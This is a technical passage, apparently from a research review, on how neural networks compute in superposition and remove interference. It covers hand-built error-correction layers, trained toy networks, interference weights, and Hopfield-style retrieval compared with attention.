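A network cannot repeat the universal AND at every layer, because the number of features would roughly square each time. A deep network instead has to compute a chosen set of ANDs, about as many as it has features, accurately enough for the next layer to use. Computing XOR as well takes little extra computation, because it equals x₁ + x₂ minus twice the AND.

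### The correction layer

The layer takes in a vector from which every feature can be read to within some error, and returns a vector that stores the same features in a new code with a smaller error. In the new code, each feature gets a random set of neurons and a random sign, +1 or −1, at each neuron in its set. A neuron joins a given set with probability 1/√(ds), so a set contains about √(d/s) neurons, or about 23 when d = 4,096 and s = 8.

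The layer first reads every feature. At each neuron, it adds up the readings of the features whose sets include that neuron, each multiplied by its sign. Reading and adding are both linear, so a single matrix can do both, and no feature needs its own neuron. If the readings were exact, each neuron would receive a whole number: 0 if none of its features is active, 1 or −1 if one is, and −2, 0 or 2 if two are. Errors in the readings shift these sums away from whole numbers.

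Next, each neuron rounds its sum to the nearest whole number. The function 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3) makes one step, which is 0 up to x = 1/3, rises to 1 at x = 2/3 and stays there. Four of these steps, shifted and mirrored, form a staircase from −2 to 2. Each neuron in the construction therefore consists of eight ReLUs, and a second matrix combines their outputs.

The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying the value at each neuron in the feature's set by the feature's sign at that neuron, then averaging the results. The average is near 1 if the feature was active and near 0 if it was absent.

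If every neuron rounds correctly, the output is exactly what perfect readings would have produced. The new code still has some interference because the sets overlap. Two random sets share 1/s of a neuron on average, so the s active features together use about one of an absent feature's 23 neurons. That neuron holds 1 or −1 instead of 0, which shifts the average by 1/23, or about 0.044. In general, the output error is about √(s/d), the same as the noise on a reading along random directions. The layer can reduce accumulated error to this level but not below it.

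### When rounding fails

A neuron rounds wrongly if the errors in its readings add up to more than 1/3. It adds m/√(ds) readings, and because the signs are random, the errors partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of that number. Hänni and colleagues prove that the layer works if the incoming error is below about

d^(1/4) / (m^(1/2) s^(1/4))

up to logarithmic factors. With more features, each neuron adds more readings, and each reading has to be more accurate. For d = 4,096 and s = 8, ignoring the logarithms:

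| Features | Readings added per neuron | Tolerated input error | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.150 | 0.044 |
| 4,096 | 23 | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| 11,600 | 64 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 100,000 | 552 | 0.015 | 0.044 |

The layer is useful only if it tolerates more error than it produces. Setting √(s/d) below the tolerated error and solving for m gives

m < (d/s)^(3/2)

which is about 11,600 features here, or nearly three per dimension.

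Rounding can also fail when the readings are perfect, if too many active features share a neuron. The staircase stops at 2 and −2, so when three active features all contribute +1, the neuron outputs 2 instead of 3. With eight active features, this happens on about one input in a hundred. It becomes more common as s grows, and the proof requires s to be below about d^(1/3), which is 16 for this width. At s = 16 the formula for m also gives 4,096 features, one per dimension, so the proof stops applying at the point where superposition would no longer add features.

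The logarithms matter a lot at this size. With 11,600 features, each neuron adds 64 readings with errors of about 0.044, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35. This is more than 1/3, so about a third of the neurons would receive too much noise. To keep the expected number of such neurons below one among the 4,096, the layer could add only about four readings per neuron, which limits it to about 720 features. Averaging over 23 neurons can compensate for a few mistakes, so the practical limit is between 720 and 11,600 features, and it may well be below 4,096.

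### Whole circuits

Hänni and colleagues run a deep circuit by alternating layers that compute chosen ANDs with layers that correct errors. They prove that a network can emulate a circuit with m values per layer and L layers if no more than s values are active at any layer. The network has 2L layers and a width of about m^(2/3)s², again ignoring logarithms. L can be as large as any fixed power of m, and the network is correct on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

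The s² factor makes this width requirement stricter than the one for the correction layer alone. Eight active features form 28 pairs, so a layer of ANDs can have many more active outputs than inputs. With a width of 4,096 and s = 8, the error after that layer is about s/√d, or 0.125, instead of 0.044, and the theorem covers circuits with only 512 values per layer, fewer than the network has dimensions. With s = 2, it covers about 33,000. At this width, the theorem describes superposition only if fewer than four features are active at once.

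Shi and colleagues caution that the bound describes the complete construction and does not measure the resources that correction alone requires. The bound also does not limit what other networks can do. Borobia and colleagues explain that Adler and Shavit's construction handles more features because it applies a threshold after every stage, while this design passes on approximate linear readings.

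### Small networks inside a large one

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the approach from ANDs to arbitrary computations. They fit T small networks, each with n parameters, into one larger network, provided only z of them are in use at a time. The larger network needs about zTn parameters, ignoring logarithms, so the number of small networks it can hold grows with its number of parameters, not just its number of neurons.

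The small networks interfere with each other in two ways. Their directions in the residual stream overlap, so an inactive network receives a little of the signal meant for an active one. The networks also share neurons, which may receive conflicting inputs. Bushnaq and Mendel reduce the effect of sharing by copying each small network's neurons onto several neurons of the large network and averaging the copies.

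Their error calculation worked for one layer but not for several. A reader calculated that the noise would grow too much from layer to layer, and in August 2025 a note on the post acknowledged that some of the mathematics was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) repairs the construction. An inactive circuit has no signal to process, but its weights still pass on noise. Let d be the width of the large network, T the number of small networks, and w the width of each small one. Without suppression, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Tw/d) per layer. In superposition the small networks have more neurons in total than the large one, so Tw is greater than d and the error would grow exponentially.

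The repaired version relies on the flat part of the ReLU. It requires every inactive circuit to ignore small errors, so that a neuron used only by inactive circuits stays at zero and passes on nothing. Some noise still gets through. Signal leaks from active circuits into inactive ones that share their neurons, and at the next layer part of it leaks back into the active circuits. In inactive circuits the error stays at about √(zw/d) however deep the network is. In active circuits at layer l, from the second layer on, it is about

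√((l − 1)zTw²/d²)

which grows with the square root of depth. Since this returning noise first appears in the second layer, a toy model with only one computing layer never meets the largest source of error.

For every circuit to work on every input, T must stay below about d²/(z²w²), ignoring logarithms. This agrees with Adler and Shavit's counting argument.

The two designs remove different errors. In Hänni and colleagues' layer, an active feature must be 1, so rounding can correct it. In the repaired design, an active circuit may hold any number, so rounding cannot correct a value of 0.73 that should have been 0.75. The repaired design cleans the inactive circuits at every layer, but it can only keep errors in the active ones from growing quickly.

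*Rotations in Superposition* tests the repaired design in a network with hand-set weights. The network was 1,000 wide and contained 557 circuits of width 4, each rotating a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle at every layer. The limit of d²/(z²w²) would allow 62,500 such circuits with one active at a time. With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than a trivial guess for four of the five rotations, and all 557 did so for the first two. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

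The errors also grew faster than the theory predicts. Once the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that only inactive circuits used, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on others. The post calls this a "seizure". One of its authors later commented that the theory works when T(w/d)² is below 0.004. For this network, that sets a limit of 250 circuits, which have 1,000 neurons in total, as many as the large network, so there would be no superposition. At a width of 10,000, the same threshold would allow ten circuit neurons for every neuron in the large network.

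Some of this difficulty may come from allowing any noise. *Block structured computation in superposition* describes an alternative with no error in its intermediate layers, because its author doubts any design that leaves noise there. In a one-layer test, a similar construction fit 16,384 circuits of width 8 into 1,280 neurons.

### A prediction for real networks

The correction layer responds much more strongly to a push along a feature direction than to a push along a random one. In the version with 1,000 features, a push of length 1 in a random direction changes each reading slightly and shifts each neuron's sum by about 0.04, which rounding removes. A push of length 1 along the direction of an absent feature shifts all 23 of that feature's neurons by about 1, so the layer outputs the feature as if it were present. Rounding also removes pushes along feature directions that are well below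 1/3 in length, so a correcting layer should have a flat region in every direction, but a much narrower one along features.

Hänni and colleagues predict that networks with effective error correction will respond nonlinearly to small changes along specific directions. They cite activation plateaus found in GPT-2 small as weak evidence. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since run a sharper test on language models by comparing feature directions with generic ones.

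### Limits of the theory

The rounding step depends on features being 0 or 1, and a staircase would destroy a continuous value by rounding it. Hänni and colleagues think it plausible that real networks often use features with several levels or continuous values, and that some features are active too often to count as sparse. They also acknowledge that their way of looking at neural computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

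The theorems are also asymptotic: they describe what happens as m grows without limit. In the universal AND construction, each neuron's subset includes a given feature with probability log²m/√d. A commenter on *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* pointed out that for 100 features and 100 neurons this formula gives 2.12, which is too large to be a probability. With 4,096 neurons, the value is below 1 only for fewer than about 3,000 features. The proof gives a width of order log⁸m/ε², and for a million features log⁸m alone is 1.3 billion.

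The networks in the proof also differ from transformers in that each layer replaces the previous vector, along with its errors. Transformer layers add to the residual stream, so a correcting layer would have to cancel the errors already there.

The main caveat is that Hänni and colleagues designed their network rather than training it, and gradient descent may find a different solution or none. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a small network trained on the universal AND task learned a dense circuit instead of the sparse one Hänni and colleagues designed. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) found a trained network that resembles the sparse codes in their design, but leaves open whether deeper networks learn anything like the correction layer.

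## Whether small trained networks learn to remove interference

Hänni and colleagues designed a correction layer by hand. Several small networks, most of them from 2025 and 2026, give early evidence on whether training produces anything like it.

### A network trained to denoise

In January 2026 Dmitry Vaintrob, one of the designers of that layer, described a network whose only task is denoising. Each input starts as a list of numbers, one per feature, with two or three set to 1 and the rest to 0. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation well below 1 is then added to every number, and the network has to recover the original list. A network with one neuron per feature could do this by rounding each number separately, but Vaintrob's main example has 3,072 features and only 1,024 hidden neurons, so features have to share neurons.

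Each neuron computes tanh(x)³, which is nearly flat around zero and levels off for large inputs. An input of 1.5 produces an output of 0.74, while an input of 0.15 produces only 0.003, so small disturbances almost vanish.

Plain squared error is a poor loss for this task because almost every correct output is 0. Suppose a network stored two active features along random directions in 1,024 dimensions and read them back linearly. Each of the 3,070 absent features would pick up interference with a variance of about 2/1,024, for a total squared error of about 6. Returning zero for everything gives an error of only 2. The best uniform scaling, which shrinks every reading to a quarter of its size, only reduces this to 1.5. A nonlinear layer can do better, but squared error still pulls its outputs toward zero, so Vaintrob rebalanced the loss to discourage this.

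For comparison, Vaintrob also trained a network with more neurons than features, and its weights settled on five values, apart from numerical noise. In the narrow network, the weights into the neurons also form clusters, around 0 and around 1.5 in size, but they look random within each cluster. This randomness arises because 3,072 directions cannot all be at right angles in 1,024 dimensions. Some features overlap more than others whichever neurons they use, and these uneven overlaps push each weight slightly away from the centre of its cluster. Physicists call such a conflict between demands that cannot all be met "frustration". The data cannot explain the randomness, because it was effectively unlimited, with all features treated alike. Vaintrob argues from a simplified theory that almost any random assignment of features to neurons is about as good as any other, so training has little regular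 structure to find.

The result resembles the random sets of neurons in the hand-built layer. But each feature has its own input coordinate here, so the network never has to remove interference left by an earlier layer. We also can't tell from the pattern of weights how much noise the network removes. With a more common activation function and a different loss, the weights formed other, less regular clusters.

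### The dispute over compressed computation

A network that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025 seemed to show that training can produce computation in superposition. It takes 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and has to output x + ReLU(x) for each. A residual connection carries x, as in a transformer, and 50 neurons compute the ReLUs. The obvious solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. Ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all features alike.

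Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the residual connection. Braun and colleagues had embedded the 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions and read them back along the same directions. Because the directions overlap slightly, the connection returns each x with a little of every other input mixed in. To produce the right output, the neurons therefore have to compute

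ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M cancels the mixing.

This extra work makes the task easier. Fifty neurons can carry at most 50 independent directions of the input. All 100 directions matter equally without M, but M makes some contribute more to the target, so the network can concentrate on those. Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's neurons mostly lay in the 50 directions that M favours. For small M, the error fell almost in proportion to the size of M, and without M the network never beat the obvious solution. To test whether the mixing merely helped training find a good solution, they also trained a network with the mixing and then continued training without it. The error immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution or above.

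Heimersheim, a co-author of that critique, studied the network again with Ferreira da Silva in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection and made each of the 100 inputs nonzero with a probability of 2%, so that two are active on average. With squared error, the network still learned half the features and ignored the rest. When they replaced the square with the fourth power (L⁴ loss), the network learned all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by the mean error, fell from 0.999 to 0.031.

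Solutions that compute only half the features have an L⁴ loss 26 to 28 times that of the trained network. The better of these solutions adds a constant to the outputs it cannot compute. Elhage and colleagues had seen something similar in a network without offsets, which simulated an offset by averaging over many features.

### How the loss changes the solution

Suppose one network is wrong by 0.5 on a single output, and another is wrong by 0.1 on 25 outputs. Both have a total squared error of 0.25. With fourth powers, the totals are 0.0625 and 0.0025, so the single large error is penalised 25 times as heavily. Squared error therefore allows a network to ignore some features completely, while L⁴ loss favours many small errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got the same kind of solution with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8, so the result doesn't depend on using exactly 4.

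Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks, which divided in the same way, and the effect of L⁴ was regular enough to predict. They extrapolated from three smaller widths that linear probes would work with up to 10.79 active features at a width of 400. They recorded this prediction before training the networks of that width, and then measured 10.51.

A loss can also make the task too easy. One commenter on *alternative models of superposition* objects to a loss that scores only the active features, because it doesn't penalize the network for making absent features look active. Language models are trained on the probability they give to the next token rather than on any of these losses, and it is unclear whether this penalizes errors in their internal features more like a squared loss or a fourth-power loss.

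### What the L⁴ network learned

Each feature in the L⁴ network has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it switches on. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's weight is about 0.34 on the neurons in its codeword and about −0.02 on all others. When one feature is positive, it pushes the other neurons slightly below zero, and the ReLU sets them to zero. The output matrix then decodes the codeword by nearly inverting the input matrix.

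Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by moving the activity that one feature produces onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. In every case, the second feature then had the strongest output. They also replaced all the weights with a formula that has only three adjustable numbers. This raised the loss by 13% when they kept the network's own codewords, and by 12% when they used artificial codewords with equal lengths and small overlaps. Random codewords that had not been adjusted to reduce their overlaps raised it by 90%. Training had therefore found a well-spread code, but probably not one that was special in any other way.

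The network limits interference partly by weakening the signal. It turns an input of 1 into an output of about 0.81, because reducing the active feature's output also reduces leakage into the many absent features. Since this shrinks the stored value along with the interference, it is not error correction. If a deep network repeated the step five times, only about a third of the signal would remain.

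In the main experiment, each feature had its own input coordinate, so the inputs did not interfere. The researchers also compressed the 100 features into 50 dimensions before passing them to the neurons, which is closer to the situation inside a transformer. The relative spread of the error across features rose from 0.03 to 0.20, still far below 0.999. With 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the spread was 0.06. The researchers did not check whether these networks use the same codewords.

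A second network learned similar codes for a task closer to denoising. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a one-layer ReLU network to report which input tokens are active, whatever their strength. A Bloom filter stores a set compactly by switching on a few bits for each item, and an item is probably in the set if all its bits are on. In the trained network, each token has a sparse pattern of neurons. The hidden layer approximately combines the patterns of the active tokens, and the output checks each token against the combination. Gibson has no complete explanation of the mechanism and cautions that results from a toy network don't directly show what larger models do.

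### Dense circuits for universal AND

Training does not always produce sparse codes. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks on the universal AND task, usually with 100 inputs, 3 of them active, and 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a linear readout. Of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, 4,656 contain no active input and 3 contain two. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that the groups of pairs with zero, one and two active inputs count equally.

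The trained network connects every neuron to every input. Each neuron uses only two different weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, the neurons then fall into four groups. With an offset of 0.05 and no other input active, they output:

| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
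|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND.

A third active input disturbs all these values. The circuit has no step that removes the disturbance, but the readout averages over the neurons in each group, which number between about 60 and 560. By Newgas's approximate calculation, the variance of the remaining error grows as s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs and d the number of neurons. With about 10 or more active inputs, training tended towards degenerate solutions, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. Some networks just output 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

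Newgas calculates that this dense circuit has a lower error than the sparse design of Hänni and colleagues when few inputs are active. But at the standard size of 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the two differ less than their names suggest, because the sparse design would still connect each neuron to any given input with probability 0.67. The network also shared its neurons when it had 4,950 of them, enough to give each pair of inputs its own, which is better evidence that training favours dense circuits. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also encourages dense circuits.

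Much of the learning may happen in the readout. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values, the readout learned a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor.

### Solutions that avoid superposition

In a toy task from 2026, a network must decide whether a first name and a last name together make one of eight famous athletes. The researchers first built a six-neuron network by hand. Each neuron responds to four of the athletes, and each athlete switches on exactly three neurons. "Peyton Manning" switches on three neurons and the mismatched "Peyton Ruth" only two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. The design needs few neurons because each one responds to several athletes, and 12 would be enough for 64 athletes.

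When the researchers trained a six-neuron network, only a couple of its neurons worked this way. The others formed pairs that used a different method, which assigns each first name a number and the matching last name its negative, such as 2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. Matching names add up to zero. Any other combination gives a positive or negative sum, which switches on one of the two neurons and counts against that combination. Two such neurons can memorise any number of names, as long as no name belongs to two people.

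The method has no interference to remove, but it discards information. Every famous pair produces zero, so a later layer could not recover the athlete's identity. Correct answers on a small task are therefore weak evidence that a network computes in superposition. A task that required later layers to use the athlete's identity would be a stronger test.

### Cross-talk in trained weights

Interference also affects the connections between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study virtual weights, which are the effective connections between pairs of features, calculated by multiplying the matrices between them. When the path between the features has fewer dimensions than there are features, the network cannot set each virtual weight separately, and some are by-products of others. Those that are useless or harmful are called interference weights.

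Olah and colleagues trained two networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so removing small weights would not separate them. The researchers call these findings very preliminary.

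*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures the same thing in the one-layer model that connects "IN" to "utions". The model's 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. In a random sample of weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average and 12.7% had no effect. The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and in each part of the model the strongest helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Training left a lot of interference in place, but most of it had little effect.

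The word "ACETYLCHOLINE" shows how the model can tolerate interference. After "IN", the highest-scoring next token is "Mrs" on the direct path from the current token, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. All three are wrong, but each path also gives a fairly high score to the correct ending, "E", which has the highest total when the scores are added. This works because the paths make different errors, as in Newgas's averaging circuit, and it doesn't require any step to clean the stored vector. The model has only one layer, so no later layer could clean it. Its training loss was still falling at the end, so longer training might have weakened some of the harmful connections.

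### An argument from singular learning theory

Singular learning theory gives a more general reason to expect error correction. It studies how many parameter settings near a given solution work almost as well. The learning coefficient measures how quickly this set shrinks as the permitted error decreases. With enough data, a Bayesian learner, which weights all settings by how well they explain the data, favours the solution with the lower coefficient when two are equally accurate.

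*Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) applies this to programs that run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads its program from a tape. Suppose the machine misreads one particular symbol of the program with probability ε each time that symbol is used. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the chance of a wrong output grows as ε, and the loss as ε². If the program instead runs the calculation three times and takes a majority vote, no single misreading can change the output, so the chance of a wrong output grows as ε², and the loss as ε⁴. Ignoring constants, keeping the loss below 0.0001 requires ε to be below 0.01 in the first case but only below 0.1 in the second. The symbol adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient in the first case and at most 1/4 in the second.

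A Bayesian learner can therefore prefer an error-correcting program to an equally accurate one of the same length. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) develops the formal theory and shows that run-time error correction makes many of the leading terms in the loss vanish, which gives upper bounds on the learning coefficient.

The errors in this argument are misreadings of the program, which correspond to noise in a network's weights. Interference is noise in its activations, and a network could tolerate one but not the other. Gradient descent is also not a Bayesian learner, and Murfet notes that nobody knows whether neural network training shares this preference. The post suggests backup heads as a candidate in transformers. These are attention heads that take over when experimenters remove another head.

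## Cleaning a representation by memory retrieval

Hänni and colleagues' correction layer removes errors by rounding, which works because every neuron's sum should be a whole number. An older method stores clean patterns and replaces a damaged pattern with the nearest one. It can repair any damage that leaves the pattern closer to its original than to any other stored pattern, but it needs the clean patterns in advance.

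### The Hopfield network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, built such a memory from simple on-off neurons. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, give the now usual version, in which each of N neurons is either +1 or −1. One randomly chosen neuron at a time takes the sign of its total input:

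xᵢ ← sign(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ)

To get the connection Jᵢⱼ, multiply the values of neurons i and j in each stored pattern, add up the products and divide by N. Neurons that agree in most patterns therefore push each other towards the same value. The network also has an energy,

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ xᵢJᵢⱼxⱼ

and because the connections are symmetric, a neuron flips only if the flip lowers E. The number of states is finite, so the network must stop at one where no single flip would lower the energy. Stored patterns that have this property, and that nearby states flow to, are attractors in the strict sense.

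Interference again limits storage. If the network starts exactly at one of P stored random patterns, each neuron's input is its correct value plus noise with a standard deviation of about √(P/N), where N is the number of neurons. This resembles the √(k/d) noise on a feature reading, except that every stored pattern contributes, not just the active ones, because the connections hold all of them. Capacity therefore grows only in proportion to N.

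Hopfield simulated 100 neurons and found that recall broke down at about 0.15 patterns per neuron. With 15 patterns, about half led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to quite different states. Later calculations put the limit at 0.138 patterns per neuron. At that load the noise is 0.37, so about one neuron in 280 flips wrongly at the first update, and each wrong neuron then disturbs the others. Adding patterns beyond the limit makes all of them, old and new, irretrievable. The limit depends on how many errors are acceptable. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) collects results showing that keeping every pattern free of errors lowers the capacity to less than N/(4 ln N). For 1,000 neurons, that is 36 patterns instead of 138.

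Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 30 neurons, flipped some neurons of one pattern, and let the network run. It reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time with up to five neurons flipped, and 20% of the time with twelve flipped. About 10% of runs from random starting points ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Yampolskaya and Mehta explain that the most common false memories, which are stable states that were never stored, are mixtures of an odd number of patterns. In a mixture of three random patterns, each neuron takes the majority value, so the mixture matches each pattern on about 75% of neurons.

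### Cleanup memory

Vector symbolic architectures, also called hyperdimensional computing, store several things in one vector and use retrieval to read them. Zhao, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trace the field to work by Plate in 1995 and Kanerva in 2009 in *Superposed Inference for Hyperdimensional Computing*. In a simple version, every concept has a long random vector of +1s and −1s. To store "colour: red, shape: round", the system multiplies the vector for "colour" by the one for "red", coordinate by coordinate, does the same for "shape" and "round", and adds the two products. Multiplying the sum by the vector for "colour" again gives the vector for "red" plus noise. A cleanup memory compares this noisy vector with all the clean ones and returns the best match.

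Suppose the vectors have 10,000 coordinates and the sum holds ten such pairs. If we scale the comparison so that a perfect match scores 1, "red" scores about 1 and a wrong entry scores about 0 ± 0.03. The highest score among a million wrong entries would be about 0.16. The memory then returns a stored vector, which contains none of the noise. But it returns only one item per query, and the system has to specify which role to read. A transformer layer that cleaned its residual stream this way would have to return all the active features together.

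Zhao and colleagues show that comparing a representation with a stored list can give the right answer without cleaning the representation. They mixed several inputs before a nonlinear encoding step, which makes it impossible in general to separate the encoded inputs exactly. They could still classify each input by comparing the mixture with stored class prototypes. This was about twice as fast and reduced accuracy by an average of 2.67 percentage points.

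### Retrieval with a softmax

Ramsauer and colleagues extended the Hopfield network to real-valued patterns. Their update is

new state = X softmax(βXᵀ · state)

where the columns of X are the stored patterns. The product Xᵀ · state scores each pattern by its inner product with the state. The softmax exponentiates β times each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The new state is the weighted average of the patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeated updates lower an energy until it levels off. A large β makes the competition between patterns sharper.

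Take the stored patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the noisy state (0.8, 0.4). The weights on the first pattern are:

| Update | β = 5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Limit | 0.993 | 0.5 |

At β = 5 the network recovers the first pattern almost exactly, but at β = 1 it converges to the average of the patterns, regardless of which one it started near. The behavior changes at β = 2 because each later update replaces u, the difference between the two coordinates, with tanh(βu/2). Repeated updates shrink u to zero unless β is greater than 2.

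Sharp competition is a problem when both patterns should be present. If they represent two features, active at 1 and 0.8, then at β = 5 the weight on the first rises to 0.73, 0.91 and 0.98 over three updates, and the second feature disappears, as it did when we repeated the ReLU in the triangle. Hopfield considered choosing one pattern a strength, because a linear memory given a 60:40 mixture of two inputs returns a meaningless mixture of their outputs. But a residual stream with 50 active features is itself a mixture. Storing whole combinations instead of single features would avoid the conflict, but there are about 2⁷⁸⁰ ways to choose 50 features from a million.

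### Capacity and separation

The separation of a pattern is its squared length minus its largest inner product with any other pattern. With P patterns of length at most M, Ramsauer and colleagues prove that a pattern has its own stable state nearby if its separation is at least

2/(βP) + ln(2P(P − 1)βM²)/β

In the example, the separation is 1. The formula requires a separation of 0.80 at β = 5 and 2.39 at β = 1, so it gives the correct result in both cases. It is stricter than necessary, because it is first satisfied at β of about 3.7, while the patterns have separate stable states from just above 2.

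The required separation grows only with the logarithm of the number of patterns. If random patterns have lengths that grow as √d, where d is the dimension, their separation grows in proportion to d, so the number of patterns can grow exponentially with d. Ramsauer and colleagues guarantee storage of at least √p · c^((d−1)/4) patterns, where p is the permitted chance of failure and c depends on β, p, d and the patterns' length. The guarantee is weak in low dimensions. In their two worked examples, with p = 0.001, it covers seven patterns in 20 dimensions and eleven in 75. With the second example's β and length scale, the formula gives roughly 10³⁰ patterns in 1,000 dimensions.

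High capacity also doesn't guarantee tolerance to noise. The proof guarantees convergence only from within a distance of 1/(βPM) of a pattern, and this distance shrinks as more patterns are stored. In the example it is 0.1, yet the noisy state converges from 0.45 away, so the true region of attraction can be much larger than the guaranteed one. But an earlier network for binary patterns reached a capacity of 2^(d/2) with regions of attraction that shrink to nothing, so it can store a pattern without being able to recover it from a noisy version.

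### The match with attention

An attention head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the vectors at the current and earlier positions by two others to get keys and values. It divides the inner product of the query and each key by √dₖ, where dₖ is the dimension of a key, and applies a softmax to get its weights. These weights are the same as those of the Hopfield update if the query is the state, the keys are the stored patterns and β is 1/√dₖ. The output is also the same if the values equal the keys. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) lists the conditions as a single head and identity projection matrices. In an ordinary head, a learned value matrix transforms what the head retrieves.

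With 64-dimensional keys, β is 1/8. Suppose a context has 1,000 tokens, and one token's key has squared length 64 and is orthogonal to all the other keys. A query identical to that key puts 75% of its weight on that token. If noise halves the query's inner product with that key, the weight falls to 5%. Training can make the head's attention more concentrated by increasing the norms of the queries and keys, which has the same effect as raising β.

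Ramsauer and colleagues measured how concentrated the attention is in each head of BERT, an early transformer language model, by counting the smallest number of tokens that together receive 90% of the weight. In the lower layers, many heads averaged over more than half the tokens. In the last layers, 90% of the weight in most heads fell on between 1/32 and 1/8 of the tokens, which would be 16 to 64 tokens out of 512. The theory allows for such heads because averages over a group of similar patterns are also stable states of the Hopfield update, called metastable states, but these heads blend tokens rather than restore a single one.

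### Denoising from clean examples

*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) shows that averaging can be the right way to denoise a vector. The network receives clean vectors from an unknown distribution and a noisy version of another vector from that distribution, whose original it has to estimate. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible originals, each weighted by its probability given the noisy vector.

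For Gaussian noise of variance σ² per coordinate, this probability falls off as exp(−‖x − x̃‖²/2σ²), where x is a candidate and x̃ is the noisy vector. If all candidates have the same length, the length terms cancel and leave a weight of exp(x · x̃/σ²), as in softmax attention with β = 1/σ². Smart and colleagues prove that, for vectors on a sphere around the origin, one attention step over the clean examples approaches the best possible estimate as the number of examples grows.

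In the two-pattern example, if both patterns were equally likely originals and the noise variance was 0.2, so that β = 5, the first is correct with probability 0.88. One update gives the best estimate, with an expected squared error of 0.21. Running to convergence raises the error to 0.24, because the later updates put almost all the weight on one pattern without any new evidence. With a noise variance of 1, the expected error is 0.48 after one update and 0.50 at convergence, where the state is the average of the two patterns. Smart and colleagues likewise find that repeated updates can move the state to a distant minimum that doesn't depend on its starting point.

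They also trained one-layer networks on three versions of the task in 16 dimensions, with 500 clean vectors in each prompt. In one version, the clean vectors lie in a random 8-dimensional subspace that changes with every prompt. The noisy vector has an expected squared error of 16, and the best estimator reduces this to 5.3 by projecting the vector onto the subspace and shrinking the result by a third. A trained network without the softmax reached this optimum. Its weight matrices were close to multiples of the identity, and the product of their scales was 0.327, close to the theoretical value of 1/3. In the version with eight clusters, the trained β was about 5.1, although the formula for very tight clusters gives 10. The loss was still close to the optimum because a wide range of scales works almost equally well.

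### When every token is noisy

In a real residual stream there are no clean examples, since the other tokens suffer from interference too. Smart, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*, add noise to every token. Their network works in two stages. First, it repeatedly moves each vector a small fraction η of the way towards an average of the others, weighted by closeness:

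zᵢ ← (1 − η)zᵢ + η Σⱼ aᵢⱼzⱼ

where the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and fall off as exp(−β‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/2). The vectors drift towards regions where many others lie, and the whole set comes to resemble the clean distribution. Then the original noisy vector queries this refined set in one last attention step, which works as it did with clean examples.

In theory, the first stage should stop after about βσ²/(2η) layers, which is 50 when β = 20, σ² = 0.5 and η = 0.1. If the network runs for too long, the vectors collapse together and lose their differences. They also clump early if β is too large, while a β that is too small averages over everything. In simulations with 5,000 vectors drawn from two clusters, the error approached the lowest possible value as depth increased. The proof of recovery takes three limits in sequence, starting with infinitely many tokens, and the researchers verify its conditions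 only for Gaussian distributions.

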